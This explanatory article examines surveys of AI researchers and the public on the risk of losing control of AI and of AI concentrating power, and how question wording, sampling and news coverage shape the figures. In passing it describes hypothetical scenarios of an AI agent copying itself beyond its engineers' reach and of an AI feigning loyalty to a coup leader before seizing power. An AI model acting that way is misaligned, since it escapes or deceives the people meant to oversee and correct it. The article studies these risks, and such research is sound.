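# How worried experts and the public are about losing control of AI and about AI concentrating power, and what news coverage does to those views

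## What the surveys and news studies measure

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future of their field since at least 2009, and pollsters now put similar questions to the public. Two worries that come up often are that people might lose control of advanced AI and that AI might put too much power into too few hands. How common these worries look depends a good deal on the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent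 and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

The two results are consistent, because a researcher who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance may still worry more about forged videos, which already circulate. That researcher would count towards the large figure in the earlier survey but not the small one in the later survey. Any single figure for how worried AI researchers are depends on the question they were asked, which people who quote the figure often leave out.

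### Losing control and concentrating power

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down advanced AI systems whose actions matter to them. For example, a company might let an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) rent its own computing power. Engineers might then notice it doing things they never asked for, try to switch it off, and find copies running on machines they cannot reach.

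Specialists define loss of control of AI differently. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term wherever human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Other definitions add that there is no clear way to regain control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews these definitions, finds no consensus, and proposes grading cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Its scale runs from "deviation", where people contain some harm fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, where containment is possible but perhaps very costly, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as extinction would be. Poll questions rarely include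 such a scale, so two respondents may both answer "worried" about losing control of AI when one is picturing a trading program that misbehaves for an afternoon and the other is picturing human extinction.

Concentration of power means AI giving a few people, firms or governments much more economic, political or military power than others can check. In one scenario from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a government under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order that helps the head of state seize power. Forethought argues that even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, and that AI could remove that need.

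Besides a coup, *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a slower route to concentrated power. In this scenario, automation lowers the value of human labour, income shifts to the owners of AI, and governments that draw most of their revenue from AI companies have less reason to look after their citizens.

The two risks overlap when an AI system itself seizes power. Forethought points out that a coup leader might rely on AI that only appears loyal. The coup could then succeed for a while before the AI takes power from the leader. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New 80k problem profile* acknowledges that some people think the distinction between a human takeover and an AI takeover means little, and count both as concentrated power.

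But AI can also concentrate power when no one has lost control of it. The clearest case is an AI that does exactly what a small group tells it. If engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, they would remove the risk of losing control but give a would-be dictator the tool he needed.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify who would end up with the power. A researcher who mainly fears a permanent dictatorship with an AI army could reasonably have counted that outcome, although most readers of the result will think of rogue machines.

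### Probability, concern, rank and support for action

A survey that specifies a risk can still measure several different things about it. Grace and colleagues measured four of them in one questionnaire, which makes the differences easy to see.

**Probability** is the most precise of the four and the easiest to misquote, because each figure applies to a particular outcome, date and often a condition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters. The median expert (half gave higher figures, half lower) put 62% on an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave lower odds of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is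 rapid. All three figures come from one panel in one survey, and a careless headline could call any of them "the risk from AI".

Headlines can easily omit the conditions attached to a survey estimate. Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point. Someone who doubts that it ever will can answer 10% and still believe the overall risk is much smaller. The term "p(doom)", a person's guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, is usually used without an agreed outcome. Some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Axios also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer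 of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calling all such estimates "a wild guess".

**Degree of concern** is a rating of how much worry something deserves, from none to extreme. People find it easier to give than a probability, but it mixes two judgements: how likely a scenario is and how bad it would be. Grace and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the two in their results. A respondent might choose "substantial" both for a flood of fake videos they consider nearly certain and for human extinction they consider improbable.

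**Rank** is how important people consider a worry compared with others. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of their respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. For the public, the nearest equivalent is salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people place it among other issues. A person can be very worried about AI when a pollster asks about it but never think about it when deciding how to vote.

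**Support for action** is another distinct measure. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety. People can want that without expecting disaster, because modest precautions make sense even against unlikely events. A deeply worried person may also oppose a particular law because he distrusts the government that would enforce it. Support for regulation is therefore an unreliable measure of fear, and vice versa.

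The format of a question affects the answers as much as its topic does. A prompted question names the risk and asks for a rating or a probability, while an open question lets respondents name their own worry. Prompting brings out views that people would not have volunteered, but it can also lead people who had no view to form one on the spot. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. The objection has some force, but their own open question has weaknesses too. It asks for only one worry, so it misses whatever comes second, and someone must sort the answers into categories. They coded "existential risk" separately from "alignment and control" and from "disempowerment". Other coders could have sorted the same replies differently and reported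 a different figure.

### Who answers

Survey results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, a polling firm might draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there. In an opt-in sample, people have volunteered for an online panel, usually for small rewards, and the pollster weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster measures, so other differences between people who enjoy filling in surveys and everyone else remain, and these could easily matter in a poll about technology.

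Surveys of AI researchers cannot draw a random sample from the whole field, because no complete list of AI researchers exists. O'Donovan and colleagues built a list of people who had written papers on the preprint server arXiv, invited 99,516 of them at random, and describe the result as a convenience sample. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of questionnaires people started. The 4,260 responses they analysed are about 4% of the invitations. Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted.

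These response rates are low, though not unusual for large surveys of specialists. They can bias the results if respondents think differently from non-respondents. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by paying participants and revealing little about the content before people agreed to take part. Only about a tenth of their respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it less likely that people already worried about AI dominated the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and assume some self-selection. The earlier survey by Grace and colleagues is therefore less open to this criticism, but neither team can know what the non-respondents believe.

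Studies define "expert" differently. Grace and colleagues count people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues used a wider list that includes social scientists who study AI, and about a quarter of their respondents said that their job did not mostly involve AI. Elsewhere, an "AI expert" may be a policy specialist who has never trained a model, or a forecaster with a good record of predictions. These people know about different parts of the problem. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether a technique for controlling AI is likely to work, a policy specialist has a better idea of what a ministry would do if the technique failed, and a forecaster may be better than both at turning vague impressions into sensible numbers.

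Different groups of experts also give different answers. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Nobody can yet say which group is closer to the truth, so a claim about what "experts believe" is incomplete unless it specifies which experts.

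### Dates and news coverage

Some surveys collect timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A timeline is best given as a spread of probabilities over years. Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' answers into a forecast with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The median year is 2047, which is not necessarily the single most likely year (the mode). A newspaper that reports only 2047 leaves out the 10% chance by 2027, which might worry its readers most.

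Communication researchers use the term "framing" for the choice of which aspects of a subject a story or survey question stresses, including what it leaves out. The framing of a survey question can greatly change the answers. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked, with much lower estimates from people who had seen example odds for other rare events.

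Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people think are important. More stories about AI could lead the public to see it as a more important issue without making anyone think that disaster is more likely.

Researchers study news coverage through content analysis, which means systematically coding and counting what articles say. The result can depend on how much of each article they code. The Axios article, for example, has a headline about AI killing everyone, but its text reports that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. A coder who recorded only the headline would class the article as alarming, while one who read to the end might call it balanced. Content analysis also can't show what readers took away from the article. That requires an experiment or repeated interviews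 with the same people.

### The main positions

Some people argue that a large share of AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe, and that everyone else should take this very seriously. Others, including O'Donovan and colleagues, respond that most researchers worry mainly about nearer harms such as misuse and misinformation. People who accept Hinton's remark about wild guesses give little weight to anyone's probability estimates, including those of researchers. 80,000 Hours argues that the concentration of power through AI is among the world's most pressing problems and that very few people are working on it.

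Critics of "doom" news coverage say that journalists emphasise extinction more than researchers do. Others complain that journalists play the danger down by treating it as science fiction or by making advanced AI sound further off than forecasters think. A more sceptical view is that coverage changes what people think about much more than what they believe.

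## The case that AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe

Most of what people quote about AI researchers' fear of catastrophe comes from one questionnaire, which AI Impacts sent out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. Researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

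Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, adds that 1,489 people answered some version of the extinction question. Of these, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and number of answers. All of these figures come from the press rather than AI Impacts' own report, so they need more caution than the October 2023 figures, which Grace and colleagues published with their method in a peer-reviewed journal.

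Researchers' answers vary widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey, almost certainly this one, in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything" and that an outsider therefore has no consensus to rely on. He is right about the spread, but it isn't very reassuring, because about half of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

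### The four surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median was 5% for "extremely bad" and 20% for "extremely good".

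The 2022 survey went to authors from the same two conferences, and 738 people replied. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, while the median for an extremely good one had halved to 10%. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts also added two questions directly about extinction, but put each to only a small random group, so one has 149 answers and the other 162.

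By October 2023 ChatGPT had come out and two widely publicised open letters had warned about AI. AI Impacts now wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 replied. Everyone got the question about long-run outcomes. Each respondent also got one of three versions of a question about extinction, which a computer assigned at random. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline:

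- The general version asked about "future AI advances causing" this outcome.
- The control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
- The hundred-year version used the general wording and added "within the next 100 years".

| Question (October 2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
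| Extinction, control version | 661 | 10% | in a chart only | 51% |
| Extinction, hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | in a chart only | 41% |
| Long-run impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 16.2% comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the general question. For the other two versions, Grace and colleagues give the means only as bars in a chart in their main text. In one place they describe the last column as the share who answered "greater than" 10%, but that can't be right, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the control version, its median would be above 10%.

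The mean for the general version is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. Both numbers are correct, but the mean is more sensitive to the answers of people who think disaster very likely.

Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also worry about catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

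In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Only one trait, the tendency to take actions to attain power, had a median estimate below 50%. That is mildly reassuring, since a well-known argument for extinction-level danger depends on AI seeking power. But 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Among the 671 researchers who answered another question, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

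Researchers were a little less worried about AI's long-run effects in 2023 than in 2022, although AI risk had become front-page news in between. Their mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because its respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the others.

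Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general version doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, 47% answered 10% or more on the general version, just short of half, so the median fell on a lower popular answer, 5%. Across all three versions, the share answering 10% or more rose from about 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. A shift of that size was enough to move the median to 10%.

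Part of that small rise could also come from a change in who replied. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10% for the 2024 survey, down from 15% the year before, with 1,580 people left in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers who saw a serious risk also disagreed about what to do about it. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5% to 9%.

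The best argument for taking the series seriously is its stability. The median has never been below 5%, in any year or on any version of the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025. She recalls that people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about it destroying humanity, and argues that if this were true, the public would have good reason to relax. The surveys show that it isn't true, and would do so even if every respondent's number were a poor forecast.

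### A part larger than the whole

The control version of the extinction question had a median answer of 10%, while the general version had a median of 5%. This is odd because the control version covers only extinction through people losing control of AI systems, while the general version also covers other ways AI could contribute, such as terrorists using it to design a virus or governments fighting a war with AI weapons. The chance of extinction through loss of control can't be higher than the chance of extinction from AI of any kind. The control version also had the higher median in 2022.

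No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions. If Anna answers 5% to the general version and Ben answers 10% to the control version, Ben may simply be more pessimistic, and might have answered 20% to the general version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random to hundreds of people, so both groups should have had roughly the same mix of pessimists and optimists. Comparing the groups is therefore a fair substitute for asking the same people both questions, apart from some chance variation.

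Chance could explain more of the gap than the medians suggest. The shares answering 10% or more were close, at 51% and 47%, and the median doubled only because one share was just above half and the other just below it. With groups of this size, a four-point gap in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference.

Still, estimates for the control version should have been clearly lower, unless respondents thought that nearly all of the danger comes from loss of control, as some may. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to picture and so made it seem more likely. Psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Or some respondents may have read the control version as a conditional, and answered how likely extinction would be if people had already lost control. They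 could then give a high number without being inconsistent. We can't tell from the published figures which of these explanations is right.

The difference between medians of 5% and 10% in these surveys is too small to show that researchers find loss of control more dangerous than all the risks of AI combined, or how much of the risk comes from misuse or war. But both groups gave answers far above zero, so it would also be wrong to conclude that researchers have no real view or think the risk is close to zero. The hundred-year question, which also covers only part of what the general question covers, got lower answers, as it should, with 41% of respondents giving at least 10%.

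The question about long-run outcomes is a stricter test, because everyone who answered an extinction question also answered this one. "Extremely bad" seems at least as broad as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and respondents had to assume that very advanced AI would exist, which should raise their estimates. Yet the mean was only 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question. A few people may have expected less advanced AI to cause the disaster, which would make their two answers consistent, but the question format more probably explains the gap. Dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people consider how likely the good ones are, which a question about extinction alone doesn't require. The lower figure may be the more considered one, and news stories about the survey seldom use it.

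### Who didn't answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two prominent researchers who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and people eager to share their opinions. She also noted that the survey's six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

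AI Impacts answers that 15% is an ordinary response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have accepted or refused because of their views on extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who didn't finish had all been among the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5%.

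The best evidence in the reply is AI Impacts' separate analysis of respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%, so AI safety activists can't be the reason the overall median is that high. On Mitchell's point about junior researchers, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

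None of this shows what Dietterich or anyone else who stayed away would have answered. AI Impacts found that some groups answered less often. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation would bias the result toward lower risk. AI Impacts concedes that it could do more, for example by paying some people much more than the usual $50 and checking whether the answers change.

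Suppose that researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else. The true share of invited researchers who hold that view would then be roughly 31% instead of 47%. That would be much lower, but still nearly a third of the researchers at these venues.

A sample that does consist of worried people gives much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly altered form of the general question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer before the event was about 50%. The comparison is loose, because most of the audience were presumably not AI researchers and the event took place more than two years later. But if the AI Impacts sample had been full of alarmed volunteers, its median would surely have been well above 5%. Self-selection might also work in the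 opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts holds this view because those companies now publish less at the venues where it looks for names. Some company researchers have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania reports on filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving,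 formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about half. These people chose to speak out, and Palisade says its interviewees are not representative, so their estimates don't show whether a proper sample of company researchers would raise or lower the survey's median.

### Funders and wording

The 2023 survey received funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Several researchers told Scientific American that the funding might have influenced the questions.

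AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has had little reason to please anyone. It also says it spent much of the money on paying respondents, which makes the sample less biased. Grace argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if taking the money obliged them to create some. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including some from organisations with known views on AI risk, and none of the logos seemed to attract more replies, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment.

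That deals well with the suspicion that somebody rigged the sample, but less well with the complaint most of the critics make, which is that a funder can shape public debate just by paying for a survey about extinction and not for one about discrimination or privacy. Grace told Scientific American that extinction should have "at least one survey" and that she didn't want it to exclude everything else. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't help much if newspapers report only the extinction figure.

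Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that it invites speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" or what the AI would be able to do. He is right that the questions are vague, but the version about losing control of AI outlines a mechanism and got the highest median, so more detail would not necessarily have produced lower numbers.

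Dietterich objects that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This objection is valid for the question about long-run outcomes, but the three extinction questions contained no such assumption and produced higher results, so the assumption can't have inflated those results. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents also read about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, so the survey did not focus on catastrophe from the start.

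People who write "5%" may not mean it. Someone who thinks a disaster extremely unlikely may write a small whole number even if they believe the chance is closer to one in a million. This may explain why the college graduates in the study by Karger and colleagues gave such tiny estimates after seeing example odds, including the roughly 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that the problem applies to its own respondents. It argues that someone with a one-in-a-million belief who wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen plenty of other small probabilities, gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are good arguments, but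 it would be better to test the question directly, which AI Impacts could do by giving the lightning example to half of its next sample.

AI Impacts' extinction questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the group acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents meant for each. Its critics mostly missed this problem. AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part, because some people wrote in about other disasters and because AI researchers in conversation often seem more worried about those. So the January 2024 headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity overstated what the survey found.

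### Researchers as forecasters

Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most survey respondents think through the risks carefully before answering. He would rather see money go to research that properly assesses each risk and benefit. AI Impacts largely agrees about the quality of the forecasts. Its respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. They also contradict themselves as a group, for instance by expecting machines to be able to do every task decades before they can do every job. AI Impacts calls the numbers "rough estimates" and says they are a reason to study the problem more seriously.

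The survey's defence is that no one can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about how things will turn out, and the guess of several thousand people who know the technology may be better than the unspoken guess of one minister. That seems fair as long as readers treat the survey as good evidence of what AI researchers believe but weak evidence of what will happen.

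People with a record of good forecasting came up with much lower numbers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters and 74 specialists how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the medians:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
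| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of that gap could arise because people who study the end of the world may well have chosen the subject out of fear of it. But the superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. The AI experts' interval is very wide because there were few of them.

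Their 3% is close to AI Impacts' 5%, especially as the tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, while AI Impacts included disempowerment. A 2019 survey is harder to reconcile with AI Impacts' results. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, with the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" among 524 respondents was 2%, which is lower than AI Impacts' 5% but still not a negligible chance of something like extinction.

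In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language whether they agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 who took part, about 5% of those eligible, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. People who think the danger is overblown can fairly point out that most respondents rejected even the plausibility of such a disaster, while others can note that more than a third of these specialists in the technology behind today's chatbots accepted it before ChatGPT existed. But the survey didn't specify how likely a catastrophe had to be to count as plausible, so a researcher who put the chance at 3% could honestly have given either answer.

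## The case that most AI researchers worry about other harms

When O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", roughly one in ten wrote about people using AI to do deliberate harm, and roughly one in thirty wrote about extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and worry about how people will use it rather than about machines escaping human control.

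The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and a paper with the answers to the open question followed in March 2026. Responses came from at least 92 countries, about three-quarters of them from people at universities or research organisations. Few of the people invited replied, and the questionnaire was only in English, so the sample can't be treated as representative of the whole field. The sample is still larger than that of Grace and colleagues in October 2023, and the survey didn't prompt respondents to think about extinction.

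### What the researchers wrote

Of the 4,260 researchers, 3,718 wrote something in reply to the open question. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussing these, the team settled on 51 and gave each answer up to three. These are some of the results:

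| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
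| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No worry at all |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

No single worry dominates, and existential risk ranks sixteenth, behind hype. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. One respondent dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI going rogue and worried instead about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

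Karanam also reports, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry as in universities. People sometimes suspect that academics are calm only because they don't see what companies are building. The similar shares give some reason to doubt this, but they can't rule it out, because "industry" covers far more than the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems.

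Researchers' expectations for AI made more difference. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Existential risk or alignment worried 5% of those who agreed, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was named by 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

### The objection to asking for probabilities

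O'Donovan and colleagues think that surveys like the one by Grace and colleagues ask the wrong kind of question, because forecasts "mask the uncertainty and diversity" found in most sciences. A researcher who has thought about extinction for years and one who has no idea but wants to finish the questionnaire may both answer 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work suggests that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, asking researchers for a number hides how uncertain they are.

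They also point out that the organisation behind the earlier survey focuses on existential risk, so its questionnaire covered a subject that respondents might never have mentioned on their own.

The first complaint is stronger against headlines than against the survey. A news story that reports only a median hides the disagreement, but readers can see it in the full spread of answers. A probability can also express uncertainty. Someone who answers 10% thinks the disaster probably won't happen but doesn't know.

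The complaint about the sponsor is fair, but it applies to both sides. The UCL centre studies responsible innovation and the public's role in it, and its paper recommends that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The survey alone can't support that recommendation. Even if every researcher worried most about misinformation, a government might sensibly spend money on a less likely danger that would do far more damage.

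### Researchers and the British public

The UCL team had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. To compare the two, they reused questions from a 2023 survey of British adults by the UK's Office for National Statistics.

The researchers and the British public did differ on AI's benefits. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. Among the British public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. More than a third of the public did not believe AI would have any positive impact on people's lives, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared.

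The researchers and the public largely agreed on harms. When they chose from a list of ways AI could have a negative impact, both groups' top three were misinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was reduced social interaction for the researchers and worse customer service for the public.

O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely because it compares researchers from around the world with people in one country, though UK-based researchers answered much like the others. Two groups can also rank harms in the same order without being equally worried. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios about AI, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat.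 The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value.

### What the 3% can show

According to the subtitle of Karanam's article, the survey "suggests" that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. That conclusion goes further than a question about a single worry can support.

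Misinformation appeared in 8.8% of the answers to the open question, but Tech Brew reports that 77% of researchers ticked it when the same survey offered a list of possible negative impacts. Some gap is natural, because ticking a box is much easier than naming your greatest worry. But it shows that researchers can be concerned about a harm they didn't name in the open question, so the 3% figure for extinction doesn't mean that the other 97% are unconcerned about it. We can't work out how many would have ticked a box for existential risk, because the ratio between the two kinds of answer will vary from one harm to another.

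The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. A count of the researchers who worry most about losing control of AI would include "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" as well as "existential risk".

The three categories about loss of control add up to 8.4%, though the share of answers in at least one of them is somewhat lower if some answers fell into more than one. The shares for all 51 categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer got about 1.4 labels. But related categories seem to overlap only a little. The four categories about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. If the overlap is similar for loss of control, about 8% of answers fell into at least one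 of its three categories, which is close to the share for misinformation and slightly above the share for jobs.

That is more than twice the 3% in the headlines, but it doesn't overturn the UCL result. Other categories would also grow if merged, and more than nine in ten researchers would still have named something else. But some of those other answers may reflect fears of catastrophe. Someone who writes "misuse" might be thinking of students cheating on essays or terrorists designing a virus, and Karanam notes that few respondents gave any details.

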